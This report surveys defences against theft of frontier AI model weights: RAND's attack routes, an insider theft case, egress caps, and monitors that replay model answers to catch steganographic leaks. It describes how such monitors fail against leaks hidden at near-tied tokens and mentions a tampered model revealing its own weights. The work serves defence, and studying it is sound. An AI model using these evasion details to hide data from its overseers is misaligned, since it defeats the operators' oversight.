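Undermining access control means breaking the encryption or the login system. Bypassing the main defences means getting around them, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Difficult access includes wiretapping, capturing electronic emissions and getting into an air-gapped network. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

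An amateur has a good chance with only three routes: software the owner hasn't updated, exposed passwords or keys, and social engineering, which means tricking staff into helping. Scores rise most between lone professionals and the next category, criminal groups and insiders. Bribery, for example, rises from 1 to 4. Even a top-priority state operation scores below 3 on two routes, a military takeover of the site and a deliberate backdoor in the access control products.

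Thefts usually combine several routes. RAND describes how attackers broke into LastPass, a password manager company, through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The attackers then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. Requiring staff to access such material only from updated company computers could have stopped the attack at the first step.

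### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert judgements. RAND asked its experts for estimates, had them comment on the combined results over several rounds, and then held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published score roughly represents the centre of their opinions and isn't a calculated average.

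The list of routes has firmer support than the scores. RAND included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if most experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. It concluded that attackers had already used the vast majority of the routes.

The experts agreed more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and more about hacking than about physical, supply chain and human routes. They came to share a strong concern about insiders, though only two of the 32 specialized in insider threats. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

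RAND assumes in its scoring that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, so the scores are a poor guide to how a developer with much better defences would fare. RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Each score applies to a single operation. If 20 amateurs each made one attempt with an independent 5% chance of success, each attempt would score 1, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

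RAND gives several reasons its scores may be too low. States probably have methods the experts had never heard of, and a state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it cheaply. For a well-defended developer, the SL1 assumption tends to make the scores too high. The scores are useful for deciding which controls belong at which level, but they can't give the probability that a particular company will lose its weights.

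### Which routes are peculiar to AI

One way to sort the routes is to ask whether a thief could use them against a company with no AI models. For 33 of the 38, the answer is yes. The other five are the ones that RAND calls AI-specific, and only two of those arise from the infrastructure that trains a model:

- exploiting existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware;
- planting new flaws in the machine-learning supply chain.

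The remaining three routes come from letting people or programs query a model: prompts that make the system run an attacker's code, reconstruction of the weights from the model's answers, and distillation.

Sixteen of the 33 general routes reach a score of 3 for a criminal group or an insider. The other 17, such as breaking encryption, tapping cables and placing an agent on the staff, reach it only for states or not at all. RAND warns that many companies may overlook the routes it rates infeasible for everyone except states. It counts eight of these, but nine routes in its table fit the description.

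This tally supports the defenders of general standards on technique, because most thieves would use methods that security teams already know and that NIST's catalogue has controls against. The tally gives less support to the standard baselines. A frontier developer differs from an ordinary company more in who might attack it than in the methods they would use, and NIST did not design the baselines for an attacker who can use all 33 general routes.

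A thief needs only one way in, so the number of routes is also a poor guide to how much special protection a cluster needs. The two routes through training infrastructure both score 4 for criminal groups, as high as bribery. In 2024 RAND considered machine-learning infrastructure less secure than what most software engineers were used to, and noted that people kept reporting serious flaws in GPU drivers. LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed that January, let a malicious program read another program's data, possibly including weights, from a GPU's memory. The supercomputer overlay's advice on clearing an accelerator between users (SC-4) addresses part of this problem.

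Some general routes also take an unusual form in a training cluster. RAND's route of "additional (less secure) copies" applies to any company with backups, but its AI examples are leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's forgotten temporary copy. State operations score 5 on this route. An operator that follows the supercomputer overlay could easily miss the danger, because the overlay treats intermediate results as having little value. A bank and a training cluster might use a control with the same name, but the cluster's operator would need different advice on how to apply it.

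### The Google engineer who copied supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, committed one of the best-documented thefts from an AI developer. According to trial evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded it to his own computer.

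The stolen material described how Google builds the machines that train and run its large models, including its TPU and GPU systems, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. The Department of Justice does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. These designs could help a rival build a cluster or show an attacker where to look for weaknesses in Google's clusters.

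While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned Google's computing platform and added "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan.

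A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint quotes the judge as saying the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On that ruling, Ding is an example of an insider with his own business plans, and his case is weaker evidence about state operations than the January verdict suggested.

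Linwei Ding received a sentence of 12 months less a day, and the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the seriousness of the theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Penalties of this size may not deter someone who hopes to found an AI company, so developers have to rely more on prevention.

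Least privilege (AC-6) might have reduced the damage, but Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about this infrastructure. Blocking the upload was a more promising way to stop him. All three NIST baselines include AC-20, the control on the use of external systems, which a company can use to forbid staff from moving confidential files to personal accounts. A determined thief will ignore such a rule unless software enforces it. SC-7(10), an enhancement of the boundary control, covers exfiltration prevention, but none of the three baselines includes it.

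Even a filter on outgoing data might have missed the transfers, because Ding sent the files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The filter would have had to distinguish personal accounts from company ones. The copying lasted about a year, so regular reviews of access logs (AU-6) would have given Google many chances to find it.

The high baseline also contains AU-6(6), under which a company compares its network logs with its records of who entered the building. If Ding logged in from China while his entry card was in use in California, that comparison could have exposed him, though probably too late to prevent most of the uploads. The case supports the view that suitable controls already exist, but the most direct one was an optional extra.

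Ding took know-how, the subject of RAND's later report on algorithmic insights. For that report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts for yes-or-no judgements and converted them to the same five-point scale. The experts rated human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, who score only 1 on all five human routes in the table for weights.

### Older breaches, and why silence proves little

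Earlier breaches at AI developers and their suppliers used familiar methods. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, gained access to sensitive information at several companies, including Microsoft, which lost source code, and the accelerator maker Nvidia. According to RAND, the group used targeted phishing and SIM swapping, in which the attacker takes over someone's phone number. IA-2 requires a second factor at login but lets the operator choose a weak one, such as a code sent by text message. Physical security keys, which RAND includes in SL2, resist these attacks much better.

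In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers that contained passwords and keys, because someone had issued an access token with wider permissions than intended. An attacker could have reached the data without breaking in, although the exposure alone doesn't show that anyone copied it. The exposed data was about 19 times the size of a two-terabyte model. Least privilege applies to tokens as well as people, and a routine check of what each token could open might have found the mistake.

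Thieves can also get in through suppliers. The attackers who breached the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor, then used its access to reach Target's network. A large training cluster also depends on cooling contractors. The general controls against this are to limit what supplier accounts can reach and to separate the building's systems from the network that holds valuable data.

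RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a leak that the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed in January 2024. Apart from these early leaks, none of the cases above is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

A lack of confirmed thefts would be weak evidence that closed weights are safe, because the owner may never notice the copying. RAND observes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay hidden for years. It also cites an earlier finding that when someone develops an attack from an unknown software flaw, outsiders typically take about five years to discover the same flaw. An owner that found a theft might also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

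Public cases are also a biased sample, because they mostly involve people who made mistakes, boasted or left a trail, such as an engineer who uploaded files to an account in his own name. These cases show that ordinary routes work against large technology companies, but they can't show how often a skilled state succeeds.

### How AI-assisted hacking changes the attacker classes

RAND's classes depend on how much skilled work a given amount of money and time can buy, and AI models are changing that. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers and concluded that the agents are now too capable for the simple settings researchers had used to test them. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Results from undefended test systems may exaggerate what a novice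 with an AI agent could do to a well-guarded cluster.

Developers of closed models can refuse hacking requests or ban the accounts that make them, but this protection is temporary. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by well under a year, so an amateur who can't get help from a closed model may have to wait only a few months for a comparable model that no company can switch off. Attacks are also becoming affordable for amateurs. Turning a Firefox security fix into a working attack costs roughly $1,000 according to Epoch AI, which equals the entire budget of RAND's amateur.

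RAND's scores give a rough upper limit on how much AI could help an amateur steal weights. If AI gave an amateur all the hacking ability of a ten-person criminal group, the number of routes on which the amateur scored at least 3 would rise from three to as many as 14. The amateur's scores would change less on the other five routes open to the criminal group, because those require someone to enter a building, plant a device, or bribe or threaten an employee.

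A change like this would alter which controls each security level requires. When RAND assigned controls to levels, it counted a route as realistic for any class of attacker that scored above 1 on it. Amateurs scored 1 on finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw, and lone professionals scored 2, so the defences against that route start at SL2. If AI raised the amateurs' score to 2, the same rule would move those defences down to SL1. RAND expected some changes of this kind and marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering, which language models were already helping to automate in 2024.

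Slow patching also becomes more dangerous if many amateurs can turn a published fix into an attack before operators install it. The supercomputer overlay's leniency towards long-running jobs was easier to justify when few people could do this. With more potential attackers, an overlay for training clusters would need shorter patching deadlines, or stronger isolation for machines that have to wait.

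AI agents could also help states, whose top-priority operations are rare partly because each one needs so many experts. If agents did much of that work, a state could attempt more of these operations, and a developer at SL4 could rely less on the resources an attack requires to deter it. The state would still need people to recruit insiders or get into buildings.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before an attacker does. This helps most with the developer's own software, which its engineers can change at once. For accelerator firmware and other products from suppliers, the developer may have to wait for the supplier to release a fix, while an attacker can start exploiting the flaw as soon as they find it.

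## Whether the size of weights makes them easier to guard

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. If the limit is low enough, a thief who has reached the weights by any of RAND's 38 routes still needs weeks or months to send them out over the network. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 security experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights or pass it on in conversation, as they could with an algorithm, and a transfer that large is harder to hide.

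General IT baselines have no close equivalent to a hard cap on outbound traffic. The nearest control in NIST's catalogue is SC-7(10), which is optional and covers exfiltration prevention. In its notes, NIST suggests watching for unusual volumes of traffic and for hidden messages, but doesn't mention a hard cap. Most organisations would gain little from one, because their secrets are small compared with their ordinary traffic. If each of the 2,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google were 100 kilobytes, a link of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) could carry them all out in under half an hour.

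### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. At an outbound cap of 1 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or 93 days. The table repeats the calculation for two looser caps and two compressed versions of the file.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file (1 TB) | Compressed fourfold (250 GB) | Compressed eightfold (125 GB) |
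|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 2.3 days | 28 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 12 days |

It is uncertain how far a thief could compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims ratios of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. The 16-fold ratio is for a model with only 1.5 billion weights, reduced to 1.15 bits per weight. From a starting point of 16 bits, that is closer to 14-fold. The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but it bases this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, not on tests of how well the recovered model works.

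These ratios are measured from 16 bits per weight. The model in the table already uses half that, so a 16-fold ratio shrinks its file eightfold, as in the last column. A 100-fold ratio would leave only 20 GB, which an attacker could send out in less than two days even at 1 Mbit/s. A result on such a small model is weak evidence about frontier models, but an operator who bases a cap on the full file size is probably setting it too high. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress. They preferred watermarking, which takes fewer resources but only helps an owner show where a stolen model came from.

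A slow transfer helps the defender only if someone has a reasonable chance of noticing it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so the thief finishes a *T*-day transfer undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, the thief has less than a 1% chance of completing the 93-day transfer undetected. Compressing the weights fourfold raises that chance to about 30%, and compressing them eightfold raises it to about 55%. Real detection is unlikely to be this regular, since an intruder who escapes notice in the first week may have found a blind spot that lasts for months.

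Slowing the copying also reduces what the thief gains. Open-weight models catch up so quickly that a thief who needed four months to copy a typical model might have done almost as well by waiting for a free one.

The cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the zone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the operator capped each server separately at 1 Mbit/s, the thief could still send 10 Gbit/s in total and take 1 TB in 13 minutes. The separate network that administrators use to manage the machines also needs a cap, because IAPS lists it among the routes by which data could leave.

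### The conflict with serving customers

A company can't cap outbound traffic below what it legitimately needs to send. A public service that generates a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send out 4 megabytes a second, or 32 Mbit/s. At that rate, 1 TB would leave in under three days. A service that also sends images, speech and video would need a much higher cap.

A training cluster can work with far less outbound bandwidth, because most of its traffic stays inside. The company's own staff can also use the models under a tight cap, up to a point. A 1 Mbit/s link carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is a lot of text for people to read. But about 600 AI agents would fill that link if each wrote 50 tokens a second without a break and sent all of it out, and a company that automated much of its research might want to run many more.

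This is awkward for the SL5 draft, whose main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes models much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and they require alternative controls where this isn't true. They also suggest ways to save bandwidth. Systems that need a lot of data can go inside the weight enclave, so their traffic never reaches the boundary. Operators can remove the text in which a model reasons before answering, or send only totals and summaries. A powerful model inside the enclave could also write a high-level plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out.

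### Who uses or requires a cap

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 as part of a security standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic added more than 100 controls at the time and singled out the egress limits as unusual and experimental. It called the first version preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. It expected the rate to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that the rate was not yet that low in May 2025.

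Setting the limits had already helped in another way, by forcing Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. An operator who doesn't know this can't choose a sensible limit and will probably also have trouble recognising a theft.

Anthropic also saw the egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case those became necessary. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows its work, though it had not focused on the physical security that a real site would need. It planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. The roadmap doesn't mention egress limits, and Anthropic withholds some details of its protections from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits are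 now.

The SL5 draft places its cap on the rate at which data can leave weight enclaves under SC-7(10) and requires hardware to enforce it. Operators must also keep a running account of outgoing data, analyse traffic patterns and look for hidden messages. Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the cap, but want operators to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Until someone settles the thresholds, two sites could both claim to meet the requirement even if stealing the weights would take a month at one and ten years at the other.

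In NIST's draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson ask for much less. They only mention that some high-security sites may cap the transfer rate at the access zone. They also point out that a data centre's storage systems often collect data from outside and may share models with other organisations. A cap at the access zone would miss any of these transfers that take another path, so the operator would have to cap those too.

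### Checking answers for hidden data

A public service needs a generous cap on outgoing data, but a thief can't use that allowance to send the weights file directly, because customers' answers are supposed to be readable text. The thief has to hide data in the wording of the answers, a technique called steganography. Several researchers have tried to detect this by having a second, trusted server reproduce each answer.

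Before it writes a token, a language model gives every candidate a score. One common method then adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. For a candidate *i* with score *l_i*, the total is

*l_i* / *T* + *g_i*

where *T* is a setting that controls how varied the output is and *g_i* is the random number. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value from which a computer can generate the same sequence again. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If a thief has made the first server choose other plausible words to carry stolen data, the two versions will differ.

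Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the trusted server already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once, typically at 3 to 10 times the throughput, according to Rinberg and colleagues. A cryptographic proof that the model ran correctly would be stronger evidence, but they report that producing one takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

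Honest servers also produce mismatches. Accelerators don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding slightly and can swap the ranking of two nearly tied candidate tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured the effect on four models with up to 32 billion weights. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed, but between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm that went off at every mismatch would be useless.

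Rinberg and colleagues instead estimate how likely each mismatch is to have an innocent cause, and calculate how much information a thief could still hide. On a model with 30 billion weights, they cut that amount to less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. They estimate that stealing 1 TB through ordinary traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter to a service checking millions of answers.

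Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues developed a way to monitor a service indefinitely without a growing risk of false alarms. They score whole answers and give most attention to mismatches between tokens that were not close to a tie, since rounding rarely explains those. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how much the next answer changes the score. If *q* is 10% and λ is 5, the largest value the rule allows, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. Honest traffic therefore tends to lower the score, while a continuing leak raises it. The monitor runs seven versions with different definitions of a suspicious mismatch and raises an alarm when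 their average score reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%, as long as the prompts, model and serving software still resemble those used to calibrate the monitor.

The monitor caught every simulated leak by a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It did much worse against a thief who knew the seed and hid data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest of these stealthier leaks.

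| Model | Weakest leak, bits per token | Caught within 250 answers | Strongest leak, bits per token | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% | 0.0304 | 0% |

The monitor nearly always failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Honest servers running them produced more of the mismatches that the monitor treats as suspicious, which made theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models aren't enough to show that the design was the cause.

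They also tested the 2025 method on the same traffic. It raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest streams and missed the simpler leak every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine evidence over many answers, and the later test treated the first "dangerous" token as an alarm. Still, the criticism doesn't come from a rival group, since Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers.

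Even the leaks that escape detection are slow. If a thief hid 0.03 bits in each token of a service that writes a million tokens a second, stealing 1 TB would take more than eight years. The 125 GB version would take about a year. The thief would also need to control all the servers and collect all the answers. However, each simulated stream had only 250 answers, so it is uncertain whether these leaks would still escape detection under longer monitoring or on models of frontier size.

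Small secrets are easier to leak. At the same rate, a 32-byte signing key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, which is a few long answers. Rinberg and colleagues also note that their check doesn't help if the model itself reveals its weights as intended behaviour, because an honest replay would produce the same text. An attacker who had tampered with training might be able to arrange this.

This kind of checking has started to move beyond research. Anthropic says it has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has not published the prototype's detection rate or false alarm rate.

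### Training across several sites

Developers who spread one training run over several data centres need very fast links between them, which conflicts with an egress limit. Suppose two sites train the trillion-weight model together, and each regularly sends the other an update as large as the 1 TB file. One update a minute requires a link of 133 Gbit/s, more than 100,000 times the 1 Mbit/s cap. Even one update a day requires 93 Mbit/s, enough for a thief who controlled the link to take the whole model in a day. Engineers can shrink the updates so that a slower link is enough, but a thief can also compress the weights to copy them faster.

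A developer could treat both sites as one protected zone, encrypt the link between them and apply the cap only to data that leaves the pair. The thief would then have to break the encryption or take over equipment at one end. Thiergart and colleagues rule this out for weight enclaves because they aren't sure encryption can protect such a link against a state. They ask for evidence on this, and for better ways to train across sites than their own idea of daily deliveries on physical media.

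This is a serious burden for a company that already trains across several sites. It would have to build one very large site, accept much less frequent updates, or settle for weaker protection than the draft requires. The draft does not estimate how much slower training would become.

### Checkpoints, couriers and smaller models

Checkpoints that stay on site cause less trouble because the operator can store them inside the enclave, where the cap doesn't apply. But a finished model usually has to leave the site to serve customers, and transferring it at 1 Mbit/s would take 93 days. The SL5 draft again requires encrypted physical media for such transfers.

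A 1 TB drive fits in a pocket, so a careless operator could let this exception undo the benefit of the cap. A courier who carries one drive a day moves as much data as a 93 Mbit/s link. Brown and colleagues leave this kind of theft out of their calculations by assuming that the thief can't copy the weights to a USB drive.

NIST's moderate and high baselines already cover physical media through MP-5, which restricts who may transport media and requires a record of each transfer. An operator could add dual authorization, so that no employee could copy the weights to a drive alone. Encryption protects the weights if someone loses or steals the drive in transit, but not if an insider encrypted it with a key they control. An egress limit therefore makes remote theft much harder, but insiders remain a threat, so a developer that adopts such a limit has more reason to supervise the few people who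 can approve a transfer.

The cap is also much less useful for small models. At 1 Mbit/s, an attacker could copy out a model with 30 billion one-byte weights in under three days. To stretch that to 93 days, the operator would have to cut the cap to 30 kbit/s, enough for fewer than 1,000 tokens a second. A developer that wants to keep a small model secret would have to rely on restricting who can access the file.

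## Whether accelerators and their supply chain can be trusted

Outside suppliers build most of the accelerators that hold a model's weights and the network equipment that enforces an egress limit. A developer can't inspect the inside of a finished chip the way it can read its own source code, and it usually relies on firmware that only the manufacturer can change.

General baselines cover firmware and suppliers, but the size of an AI fleet makes those controls hard to apply. Besides the BMC, Guo and Tomlinson list GPUs, network cards, storage controllers and the software that starts the motherboard as components with their own firmware. An operator with 50,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and 20 such components in each server would have to track 125,000 pieces of firmware. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about seven a day. Each replacement brings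 in a device that nobody on site has checked and sends out one that has handled model weights.

NIST's catalogue includes a control, SR-3(1), for buying from several suppliers so that one supplier's flaw doesn't affect everything. This is hard to apply to accelerators because few companies make frontier ones and a single training run normally uses identical chips. Thiergart and colleagues ask for diversity only where it is feasible, with compensating controls elsewhere.

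### One accelerator from factory to disposal

The table follows an accelerator through its working life and gives a relevant NIST control for each stage.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Control | In which NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Someone builds a backdoor into the chip | SR-9(1), anti-tamper measures throughout development | High |
| Shipping | Someone swaps in a counterfeit | SR-11, component authenticity | All three |
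| Acceptance | A promised security feature doesn't work | SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | None |
| Installation | An unknown device joins the cluster | IA-3, device identification and authentication | Moderate and high |
| Start-up and firmware updates | The device runs altered firmware | SI-7(9), verification of the boot process | None |
| Repair | A technician copies data or plants a device | MA-5, maintenance personnel | All three |
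| Disposal | A buyer recovers keys or data | SR-12, component disposal | All three |

The baselines require the least in the areas where a state would have the biggest advantage over a criminal. The supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate baseline, so it leaves out SR-9, the control for tamper protection.

Manufacture is the hardest stage for a buyer to check. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added at this stage could bypass every other protection on the chip. They want manufacturers to guard against tampering during design and production, and to require the same of their subcontractors. A buyer can write these requirements into a contract but has little means of verifying that they are met.

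Shipping is easier to protect. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes hardware that won't start until the customer enters a secret known only to the customer and the manufacturer. A thief who intercepted the delivery couldn't simply switch it on, though the lock might not stop someone from adding a component to the board. To detect such tampering, the SL5 draft includes physical inspection of critical hardware, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical testing.

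Thiergart and colleagues want the developer to test a sample of accelerators at acceptance. The tests check that the server can't read protected memory, that the chip can identify itself and its firmware, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. A sample is enough to find a design fault, because all the chips share it, but it is likely to miss tampering with a few devices. If an attacker altered 10 accelerators out of 50,000 and the operator inspected 500 at random, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the altered ones.

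When an operator sends a failed accelerator back to the manufacturer and receives a refurbished one, it has to check the replacement as it would any newly delivered hardware. Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure* recommends checking hardware on arrival, periodically during use, and before disposal or resale. Eclypsium sells a product for doing this, but its warning that a fully patched device may still be compromised is sound, because an update fixes a vulnerability without removing an attacker who has already exploited it.

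### How a chip identifies itself and its firmware

Operators can't inspect 125,000 pieces of firmware by hand, so they need the devices to report on themselves. The Open Compute Project (2020), an industry group of data centre operators and suppliers that share hardware designs, published a specification for this because there was no open, standard and automated way to check the parts from many suppliers inside a server.

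A device's report is only as reliable as its root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on without being able to check it. Manufacturers often put its first instructions in read-only memory, which makes them hard to alter. Ruiloba Portilla notes that this also makes mistakes in them hard to fix, which is a reason to keep the root of trust small.

Secure boot uses the root of trust to block unauthorised firmware. The manufacturer signs each firmware release with a private key and stores the matching public key in the chip. At start-up, the chip checks the signature and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. An attacker might still install a genuinely signed old release with a known flaw, so Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* includes a way to revoke old firmware.

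Measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Before each stage of the start-up process hands over control, it computes a hash of the next stage, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then adds the hash to a protected register. In a common design, software can't write to the register directly, but can only update it by the rule

*R*_new = *H*(*R*_old ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the new hash, ‖ joins the two values together, and *H* is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they ran. A malicious program can't erase the evidence of itself, because the previous stage recorded its hash before it started.

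Attestation lets an outside computer, called the verifier, check that record. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the accelerator a fresh random number.
2. The accelerator signs the number and its boot measurements with a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks that the manufacturer issued the key and that the measurements match an approved list.
4. If everything matches, the verifier tells the system that holds the model's decryption key to release it to the accelerator.

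The random number in an attestation request prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer from a healthy device. Unlike secure boot, attestation depends on keeping a private key secret inside the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can make another computer pass as the genuine accelerator.

Confidential computing protects data during processing. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator receives the key only after it passes attestation. It decrypts the weights in an area that the server's administrators and operating system can't read, and encrypts results before sending them out. An intruder who took over the server would find only encrypted data.

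Even when attestation works as designed, it identifies the firmware but doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws. It also replaces trust in the people who run the server with trust in the company that made the chip and holds its signing keys. That is probably a good exchange for a developer renting machines from a cloud company it barely knows. A developer that owns its data centre mainly gains protection against its own administrators and intruders who obtain administrator access.

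### What current accelerators offer and what SL5 requires

Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the Hopper generation. Thiergart and colleagues report that in the next generation, Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a protected environment in the server's CPU. A flaw in the CPU could therefore expose weights held in the GPU.

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 system, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia describes the system as the first trusted execution environment (a hardware-isolated area) to cover a rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

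A cluster of 50,000 GPUs would fill about 700 of these racks. Traffic between racks needs separate protection, and Nvidia claims its DOCA software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 Gbit/s, according to Tech Edition. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme includes an Nvidia talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system. With several failures a day, operators would have to repeat that check often, and a replacement part with slightly different firmware might fail it even if nobody had tampered with it.

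AMD and Google have made their clearest public commitments on the root of trust. Both helped found Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their products. According to Microsoft, AMD's MI300X accelerator was also among the first products with a published summary from an industry security review. Google has for years fitted its servers with Titan, a security chip it designed. None of this establishes that an AMD or Google accelerator can prevent a compromised server from accessing its memory.

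The SL5 draft requires that protection. The accelerator must control its own memory isolation, and the server must not be able to override it, even with administrator privileges. The accelerator must block the server's access before decrypting any data and finish encrypting the results before restoring it. Thiergart and colleagues also require encryption on every link between chips. Vera Rubin appears to provide this within a rack, but encrypted links don't establish whether the GPU or the CPU controls access to memory.

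The draft also covers the programs that run on the accelerator. Even if an attacker who controlled the server couldn't run malicious code, they could still leak the weights by calling approved operations in an unusual order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see two promising approaches. In one, firmware checks that operations follow an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design that also removes the need to trust the CPU. In the other, the developer combines many small operations into larger ones and checks in advance that these can't leak data. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complex. Neither approach is yet known to be practical for everything a frontier developer does, including training and research on a model's inner workings.

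The last major requirement is tamper protection, which has to cover the root of trust and also the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted. A chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. A developer that wants these features has to persuade a manufacturer years in advance to include them.

### Attacks that work from a distance

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one program can corrupt another's data in a GPU's memory. Changing a single bit cut the accuracy of an image recognition model from 80% to 0.1%. The attacking program had to share the GPU with the victim, and the card's error correction was switched off. The attack worked on the RTX A6000, a workstation card, but the researchers found no such errors on the A100, a data centre accelerator. The attack damages a model rather than stealing it, and needs no physical access. Operators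 can reduce the risk themselves by turning on error correction, as Nvidia advised in response.

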